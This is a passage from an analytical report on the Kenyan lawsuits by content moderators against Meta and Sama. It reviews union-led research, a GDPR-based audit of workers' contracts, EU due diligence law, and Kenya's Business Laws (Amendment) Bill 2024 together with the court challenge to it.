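Two of the petitioners also connect the litigation to academic research. Mathenge, a former annotator and team leader at Sama, co-founded the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, and Okinyi sits on its steering committee. The committee's other members are James Oyange, who moderated TikTok for Majorel, and Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi and Sonia Kgomo, who moderated Facebook for Sama. Malgwi and Kgomo lost their jobs when Meta's work moved to Majorel, which led to the dismissed moderators' case.

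The organisation calls itself a union but is not yet legally registered as one. According to Pidoux and colleagues, difficulties with local government have prevented it from registering, which also cuts it off from independent funding. Several of its spokespeople say the industry has blacklisted them.

Some of the same people have published through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers choose the questions, interview colleagues and decide how to present the results. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* is a documentary about how conditions at Sama led to the union. Okinyi wrote about Remotasks, a labelling platform that closed thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024. Malgwi, a clinical psychologist, designed a mental health programme for data workers.

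These inquiries give details that outsiders would struggle to get, such as how colleagues who feared dismissal began to organise. They are also the work of people with a stake in the dispute. Mathenge says he wants to help workers unite, and he interviewed his own former colleagues. His film is good evidence of what the union's founders experienced and believe, but it does not show how typical they were.

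### An audit using European privacy law

The union's five committee members also co-wrote two academic studies with PersonalData.IO, a Swiss data-rights organisation. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) examined whether moderators could use European law to get the employment papers they had never received. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers argue that workers in Africa can use it too if their employer moves personal data into or out of Europe.

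Between November 2024 and March 2025, five former workers sent requests, three to Teleperformance and two to Sama. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied. When the workers persisted, Sama sent four folders of files on each person. Teleperformance sent much less, and one of its former workers never received a contract. The researchers obtained three contracts, one appointment letter and two non-disclosure agreements.

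The papers bear on a point in the litigation, Sama's claim that its recruits knew what the job was because the offer letter named it. In the files, "Content Moderator" appeared in an offer letter and a contract extension, but not in the main contract. A document describing one worker's duties referred to helping "our community" and did not mention moderation or traumatic material. The files support Sama's claim that the letter named the job, but also the moderators' complaint that nobody had properly explained the work.

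Sama paid the workers 40,000 shillings a month plus a 20,000 allowance, which matches the 60,000 that some moderators reported to the press. One worker had a contract renewed for a single week. Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees and company operations, lasted five years after the job ended, and allowed the company to seek court orders against anyone who broke them. These terms help explain why the same few people appear so often in this research.

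The audit covered five workers who had already spoken out in public, so they cannot represent the industry, and Tighanimine and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They place the two Sama workers in Nigeria, but the workers' files contain work permits and foreigners' identity cards, so the two were probably migrants in Nairobi.

The study cites press reports about the Kenyan lawsuits as background. It also uses Motaung as an example of a client's power over its contractors, but it goes too far in stating as fact that Sama, Meta and Majorel retaliated "in concert" against workers who had joined his protests. No court has found this after a trial, and the allegation about Majorel comes from the later case over the 2023 dismissals.

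### A map of 17 firms

Pidoux and colleagues wanted to know which firms do data work in Africa, for whom, and under what conditions. They searched the websites of companies that union members knew from experience. The union also circulated an online questionnaire, which 81 people answered at least in part. Their map shows 17 firms with links to 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Most clients are North American or European, though six firms have their headquarters in Africa.

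Of the 58 people who answered a question about pay, 47 reported earning $500 a month or less. The study's figure of 42 leaves out five who earned under $100. Thirty-eight of 62 said they worked more than eight hours a day, and 52 of 63 feared reprisals for speaking up.

The map's firms and locations are more reliable than its figures for company size, which list more than three million employees for a firm called Africashore. The survey's weakness is that the union recruited the respondents, 83% of whom were out of work. People who had lost their jobs may have felt freer to speak, but may also have been angrier.

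Fifteen of the study's respondents named Facebook or Meta when asked which company they had worked for, and four of those named no contractor. To help explain such answers, the study points to the unsettled question of who employs moderators, citing a news report on Ongaya's "true employer" ruling and Meta's plan to appeal. The litigation's documented influence on the two studies is modest. Neither uses the court evidence as data, and the main findings of both would stand without the lawsuits.

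### Sama's account and Fairwork's scores

Sama calls itself an "ethical AI" company and says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. It told Perrigo that workers on the OpenAI project could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 an hour it charged also paid for premises, benefits and supervisors. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the whole difference between the fee and the wages as profit, but a weaker answer to the complaint about low pay, since the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama would not say which jobs paid near the top of its range.

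The end of the contract also supports part of Sama's case. When managers told the labellers that they would no longer have to read such material, some objected that the work was how they fed their families. Most moved to other projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs.

Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford University, has assessed Sama on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Sama at first met none of the thresholds. It then supplied more evidence and made 24 policy changes, which brought its score to 5 out of 10 in 2023. In the 2024/25 follow-up, its score fell to 3.

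Because Sama took part voluntarily, Fairwork could examine contracts and company policies that most researchers never see. The first rise in Sama's score is hard to interpret because either better paperwork or better conditions would have raised it. The later fall is more worrying for Sama, which had left moderation by then and could not attribute the fall to the Facebook work.

### Does one contractor stand in for an industry?

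Much of this research on data work in Africa concerns one company, Sama in Nairobi. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 71% of those who named an employer had worked for Sama, and 94% of those who gave a location were in Kenya. Only three of the 81 respondents had worked purely as labellers. The OpenAI investigation, the Fairwork scores, Mathenge's film and the lawsuits also concern Sama, so readers could easily mistake these sources for independent evidence of an industry-wide pattern.

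The survey suggests that some findings about Sama do not apply to other companies. Fourteen of the 15 people with contracts of under three months had worked for Sama. Nearly half of the Sama workers hired for six to eight hours a day said they worked longer, while most of Majorel's workers stayed within their hours. The focus on Sama does not always make the industry look worse, since all nine respondents who earned more than $500 a month had worked there.

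Other complaints are more widely shared. Low pay and severe stress each troubled more than 80% of the Sama workers and about 73% of those from Majorel, though that is only eight of 11 people. In the audit, Teleperformance's contracts had vague job titles and let managers change a worker's duties. Sama's contracts also left tasks undefined.

The best defence of the research is that secrecy limits which firms anyone can study. Sama is unusually visible because its workers sued, organised and talked to reporters, and because the company gave Fairwork access. Studying Sama closely can show how a client sets the rules while a contractor signs the contracts, and lawyers elsewhere can look for the same arrangement in their own countries. But estimating typical pay or rates of illness requires data from workers at many more firms. Researchers may reach some of them through the Data Labelers Association,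 a newer Kenyan group. Its secretary general annotated pornography for an AI company and posed as a chatbot for lonely customers, according to Koebler (2026) in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. The association's members could extend the evidence beyond moderation, though not yet beyond Kenya.

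## Due diligence rules and Kenya's bill to shield client companies

The moderators in Nairobi want judges to hold Meta responsible for harm that has already happened. Legislators can also decide in advance what a client company owes to its contractors' workers. The European Union has done this for very large companies, although it weakened its rules in 2026, before they took effect. Kenya's parliament is considering a bill that would direct workers' claims at the contractor rather than the client company.

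### From UN principles to European law

Many of these rules go back to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company should not cause or contribute to abuses, and should try to prevent those linked to its products or services through its suppliers. It does this through due diligence, in which it looks for people its business might harm, changes what it or its suppliers do, checks whether the changes worked, and reports on them. If it helped to cause harm, it should help to repair it.

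A company with leverage over a supplier should use it. Meta had plenty of leverage over Sama, which said Meta was its only moderation client.

The principles are not binding, so nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring them. Meareg and Tekle use them in the Ethiopian petition as a standard for judging Meta's conduct. The principles are 11 years older than the petition, so they influenced the case, not the reverse.

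The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns much of this procedure into legal duties. The European Commission proposed it in February 2022, three months before Motaung sued, so the Kenyan cases cannot have prompted it, and the directive does not cite them. The EU adopted the directive in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026. The amended version applies to far fewer companies, which have until July 2029 to comply.

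### Meta and Sama under the directive

Suppose Meta's old moderation contract with Sama were still running in 2030. Meta would be large enough for the directive to apply, because it earns tens of billions a year in Europe and the threshold for a foreign company is a turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU, regardless of how many people it employs. An EU company must have more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion.

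Sama would count as a business partner under the directive. Its parent company, which signed the agreement with Meta Platforms, Inc., would be a direct partner, and the Kenyan subsidiary that hired the moderators would be an indirect one. The directive covers both if their work relates to the service Meta provides, as removing Facebook posts does. Data labelling should count too, because the definition includes the development of a product or service.

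Meta would first survey its operations and suppliers broadly to find where harm was most likely and most serious. After years of lawsuits and press coverage, it could hardly overlook moderation in Nairobi. It would then have to examine that work closely and take suitable measures, such as agreeing a plan with Sama, adding protections to the contract and changing its own practices. If the moderators are right that Meta set the pace of their work, a clause requiring Sama to look after its staff would probably not be enough, and Meta would have to relax its targets.

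Meta would also owe a remedy for harm it caused alone or jointly with Sama, but not for harm Sama caused by itself. A European regulator would therefore face the same factual dispute as the Kenyan judges over who controlled the work. But it could demand the outsourcing contract, which the companies never produced in Nairobi.

A moderator or a union could complain to Meta, or take evidence to a regulator with the power to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Suing would be harder because the 2026 amendments left liability to national law. They removed the common EU standard in the 2024 version, which gave victims a right to compensation even for harm outside Europe. Under the EU's general rules on cross-border claims, a court in Dublin would usually apply the law of the country where the injury happened, which for Sama's moderators is Kenya. A Kenyan law protecting client companies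 might therefore also help Meta in Europe.

### Platform standards and proposals for data workers

Governments, employers and unions at the International Labour Organization (ILO) agreed in June 2025 to draft a convention on platform work, which would bind only the countries that ratify it, and a non-binding recommendation. They scheduled the final round of negotiations for June 2026. The text agreed in 2025 does not cite the Kenyan cases. It fits them imperfectly because the Nairobi moderators did not work through an app, and it would be more useful to people who label data on a platform such as Remotasks.

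In Nairobi in April 2025, UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, launched an alliance of content moderators' unions. The alliance wants companies to limit moderators' exposure to disturbing material, drop unrealistic quotas and provide long-term mental health care. These demands resemble those in the Kenyan petitions, but moderators elsewhere had already made similar complaints, so the petitions may not have inspired them.

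The cases influenced the work of SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. In *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech’s power*, SOMO uses the moderators' lawsuits to explain how technology companies influence governments, and interviews Mutemi. Its *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) addresses the wider problem of the terms on which people label and clean data.

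### The law review that Ongaya ordered

Kenya could have reviewed its own law first. In June 2023 Judge Ongaya told five bodies to study how well the law protected digital workers, and to report before the court decided the dismissed moderators' case. The judge did so because both sides had described moderation as hazardous to mental health. Mwananchi's *How cases against technology giants could shape digital jobs in Kenya* lists the five as the human rights and equality commission, the Central Organisation of Trade Unions, the labour and health ministries, and the Attorney-General.

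The order was the litigation's most direct attempt to improve the law, but it seems to have achieved nothing. No report from the five bodies is known to have reached the court, and the Court of Appeal presumably ended any duty to write one when it lifted Ongaya's orders in September 2024. Less than two months later, Kenya had a bill on outsourced work that was guided by the outsourcing industry.

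### What the bill would change

The bill is the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, or Senate Bill 51, dated 11 November 2024. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, sponsored it. Most of it concerns investment permits, housing, land and counterfeit goods, and only Clauses 10 to 12 deal with outsourced work.

Parliament considered another bill of the same name at about the same time. According to the parliamentary monitoring site Mzalendo, President William Ruto signed that bill, National Assembly Bill 49, on 11 December 2024. EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) lists banking, microfinance and special economic zones among the areas the act changed, but not employment. The shared name still causes confusion; The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, for example, describes the Senate bill as mainly about banking and microfinance.

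Critics usually object to Clause 10. *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* (Wanjiku, 2025) reports the view that this clause makes contractors solely liable to their workers. As introduced, however, *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Parliament of Kenya, 2024) only changes definitions in Clause 10 and sets out the rule on liability in Clause 11.

Under Clause 10, "employee" would expressly include anyone who works remotely or on site in an outsourcing arrangement. "Employer" would still mean a person who has entered into a contract of service, including that person's agent or manager, and the contract could still be unwritten or implied. Courts could therefore still use most of the reasoning by which Ongaya treated Meta as the employer and Sama as its agent.

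Clause 11 is more helpful to Meta. It would require an outsourcing firm to make sure its workers had the tools they needed, even if another company owned those tools. The firm would also "be responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the contract of service, and could not defend itself by arguing that someone else had benefited from the work.

Clause 11 does not expressly stop a worker from suing the client as well. SOMO's conclusion that workers could sue Sama but not Meta is a reasonable prediction of how judges would read the clause. Meta's lawyers could argue that Parliament chose the contractor as the responsible party and meant to exclude everyone else. They could also argue that using Meta's software no longer suggests employment by Meta, since the Act would treat the use of a client's tools as a normal part of outsourcing.

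The bill defines outsourcing as the transfer of activities "and decision rights" to another firm under a contract. If Meta kept the decisions about rules and pace, the moderators could argue that the arrangement was not outsourcing under the bill. To prove otherwise, the companies might finally have to show the court their contract.

Constitutional claims would be safer, because ordinary legislation cannot override the constitution. Kivuva, in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, expects the existing cases to continue for this reason. The bill also has no provision applying it to cases already in court. The people with most to lose are future workers who want to bring an ordinary employment claim against a client over wages or dismissal.

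Supporters present the bill as a gain for workers. Capital News reported that in July 2026 Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, told lawmakers that Clause 10 would "fully recognise remote workers", who may have neither an appointment letter nor a physical workplace. That could help people who work from home with little paperwork, but it would have done much less for the Nairobi moderators, who had written contracts and an office.

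### Ruto's promise and Meta's denial

At a public meeting in December 2024, President Ruto looked for Sama's representative in the room. He said Sama had "really bothered" him about the lawsuits against it and had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. "We have changed the law," he said, so "nobody will take you to court again on any matter."

Ruto was wrong about both the law and its effect. The Senate did not give the bill its first reading until March 2025, and the bill would make Sama easier to sue. Sama's client has the most to gain from it.

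The speech is still the best evidence that the litigation helped to produce the bill, because the president publicly linked the two in it. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) also reports that Sama took its legal problem to the president. Senator Cheruiyot called the change the outsourcing industry's "ask to us as a country". In *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers* (Kihaki, 2024), he explains that the trade ministry compiled the bill from proposals by different industries.

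The September 2024 appeal ruling may have influenced the bill less than the bill's timing suggests. SOMO quotes a speech Ruto gave earlier, at an event attended by Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's public policy. Ruto thanked Meta and promised to rework the law for outsourcing companies. SOMO dates the event to March 2024 but calls it an Independence Day celebration, which Kenya holds in December. If it took place in March 2024 or the previous December, Ruto was planning new legislation before Meta lost its appeal.

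Meta denies advocating for the bill. The public evidence does not contradict this, since it points to Sama and the outsourcing industry. SOMO suggests that Meta may never have needed to ask, because its contractors made the threat of leaving clear enough. This is plausible, but no denial from Meta could disprove it.

### The challenge and the bill's present stage

The Senate passed the bill on 7 August 2025, according to Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*. By early September, The Oversight Lab and about 35 workers, including moderators, ride-hailing drivers and people who train algorithms, had gone to the High Court. Mutura (2025), in *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*, reports that the petitioners accused the Senate of denying them a hearing after intensive lobbying by technology companies. They wanted the court to declare the Senate's procedure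 unconstitutional and permanently stop the bill.

The petitioners said a Senate committee had received their written comments but never properly considered them or published a report on public participation. The Senate answered that the case was speculative and interfered with Parliament's work. The petitioners replied that the harm had already happened, because the Senate had voted without hearing them.

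Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition in June 2026 as "premature, speculative, and legally unsustainable", as Lawi (2026) reports in *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*. The judge reasoned that the National Assembly could still amend or reject the bill, and that workers could put their case to its members. The ruling did not settle whether a law with these clauses would be constitutional, and the petitioners can return to court if the bill passes.

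In July the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, with debate due to resume on the 28th. It is not known to have become law since. By July the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, which had strongly opposed the bill in 2024, was asking for amendments. Its chairperson, Frida Mwangi, called it "a good bill" but said it left out people attached to outsourcing firms. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement, wants Clause 10 to classify people hired online as employees instead of independent contractors.

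### Does liability drive jobs away?

The government defends the bill by arguing that companies will take their work elsewhere if workers can sue them too easily. Events in 2023 give this some support. Eight months after Motaung sued, Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation, and Meta's work later went to Ghana. The moderators and Sama still disagree about whether the lawsuit was the cause.

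The layoffs of April 2026 are weaker evidence. Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract that was mostly for labelling AI training data. Nzomo (2026), in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*, quotes Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, as saying that "client programmes evolve", but gives no reason from Meta. Nzomo notes that clients generally end such contracts when they change strategy, automate the work or move it to another country. Nzomo also suggests that past disputes affected how clients assess risk, but does not show that they affected this contract.

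*Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, by the labour rights group Equidem, places the job losses "in the wake of sustained judicial scrutiny" and accuses Meta of walking away from its responsibilities. Equidem and the government draw opposite conclusions from much the same sequence of events, but the timing alone does not show that the lawsuits caused the layoffs.

The timing is awkward for the government. Meta was still buying work from Sama nearly four years after Motaung sued, and about 19 months after the Court of Appeal allowed the cases against Meta to continue. By the time Meta ended the contract, the bill had already passed the Senate, but the prospect of legal protection did not save those jobs. Weeks before the layoffs, another company, ADEC Innovations, had pledged $10 million and 2,000 outsourcing jobs in Kenya. Those jobs may not materialise, but the pledge suggests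 that the litigation had not deterred every investor.

Kenya's dependence on a few large clients explains the scale of the job losses better than liability rules do. One decision by Meta put more than a thousand people out of work. No rule on who can be sued would have prevented that, and the European directive would not have stopped Meta from ending a contract for commercial reasons.

If liability drives jobs away, it also makes little sense to put more of it on the firms that provide them. A commercial lawyer quoted in TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* warned that the bill could deter outsourcing companies by raising their legal risks and costs. Those companies might accept this to keep their clients, but that would mean the bill's real concern is the clients' liability, as its critics say.

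Ride-hailing companies have made a similar argument in Kenya. When regulators proposed capping the commission charged to drivers at 15%, Uber and Bolt warned that the country would lose tens of thousands of economic opportunities. The government settled on 18% in 2022. Uber challenged the rules in court, then dropped the case, said it would comply and stayed in Kenya. A drivers' union later accused both companies of charging more than the cap. The comparison is limited because Uber has to operate where its passengers are, while Meta can send posts and video clips to workers almost anywhere.

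Mutemi's objection centres on that mobility. She calls the bill "legislative capture" and told SOMO that Meta's message to governments is "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move". On this view, the threat works if politicians fear that lawsuits drive companies out, whether or not they do. The statements by Ruto and Cheruiyot support her account of how the bill came about. Gathimba likewise argues that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has in effect taken Meta's side.

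A government with many unemployed young people has good reason to worry about losing employers, and listening to those employers does not in itself mean that they control policy. The stronger complaint is that access was unequal. Sama could take its problem to the president, while the workers say the Senate ignored their written comments.

Due diligence law is less vulnerable to companies' threats to relocate. Under the EU directive, Meta's duties would still apply after work moved from Nairobi to Accra, because they depend on its sales in Europe rather than its contractors' location. Kenya cannot achieve this alone, since its legislation does little for moderators in Ghana.

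In November 2026, the Oversight Lab demanded compensation, investigations and tighter regulation in a statement called *How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour*. According to Ngugi, the Lab's complaint is that workers have to pursue a contractor because they cannot reach the company that benefits from their labour. Clause 11 would strengthen the contractor's duty to answer such claims, but it would not help workers reach the client.
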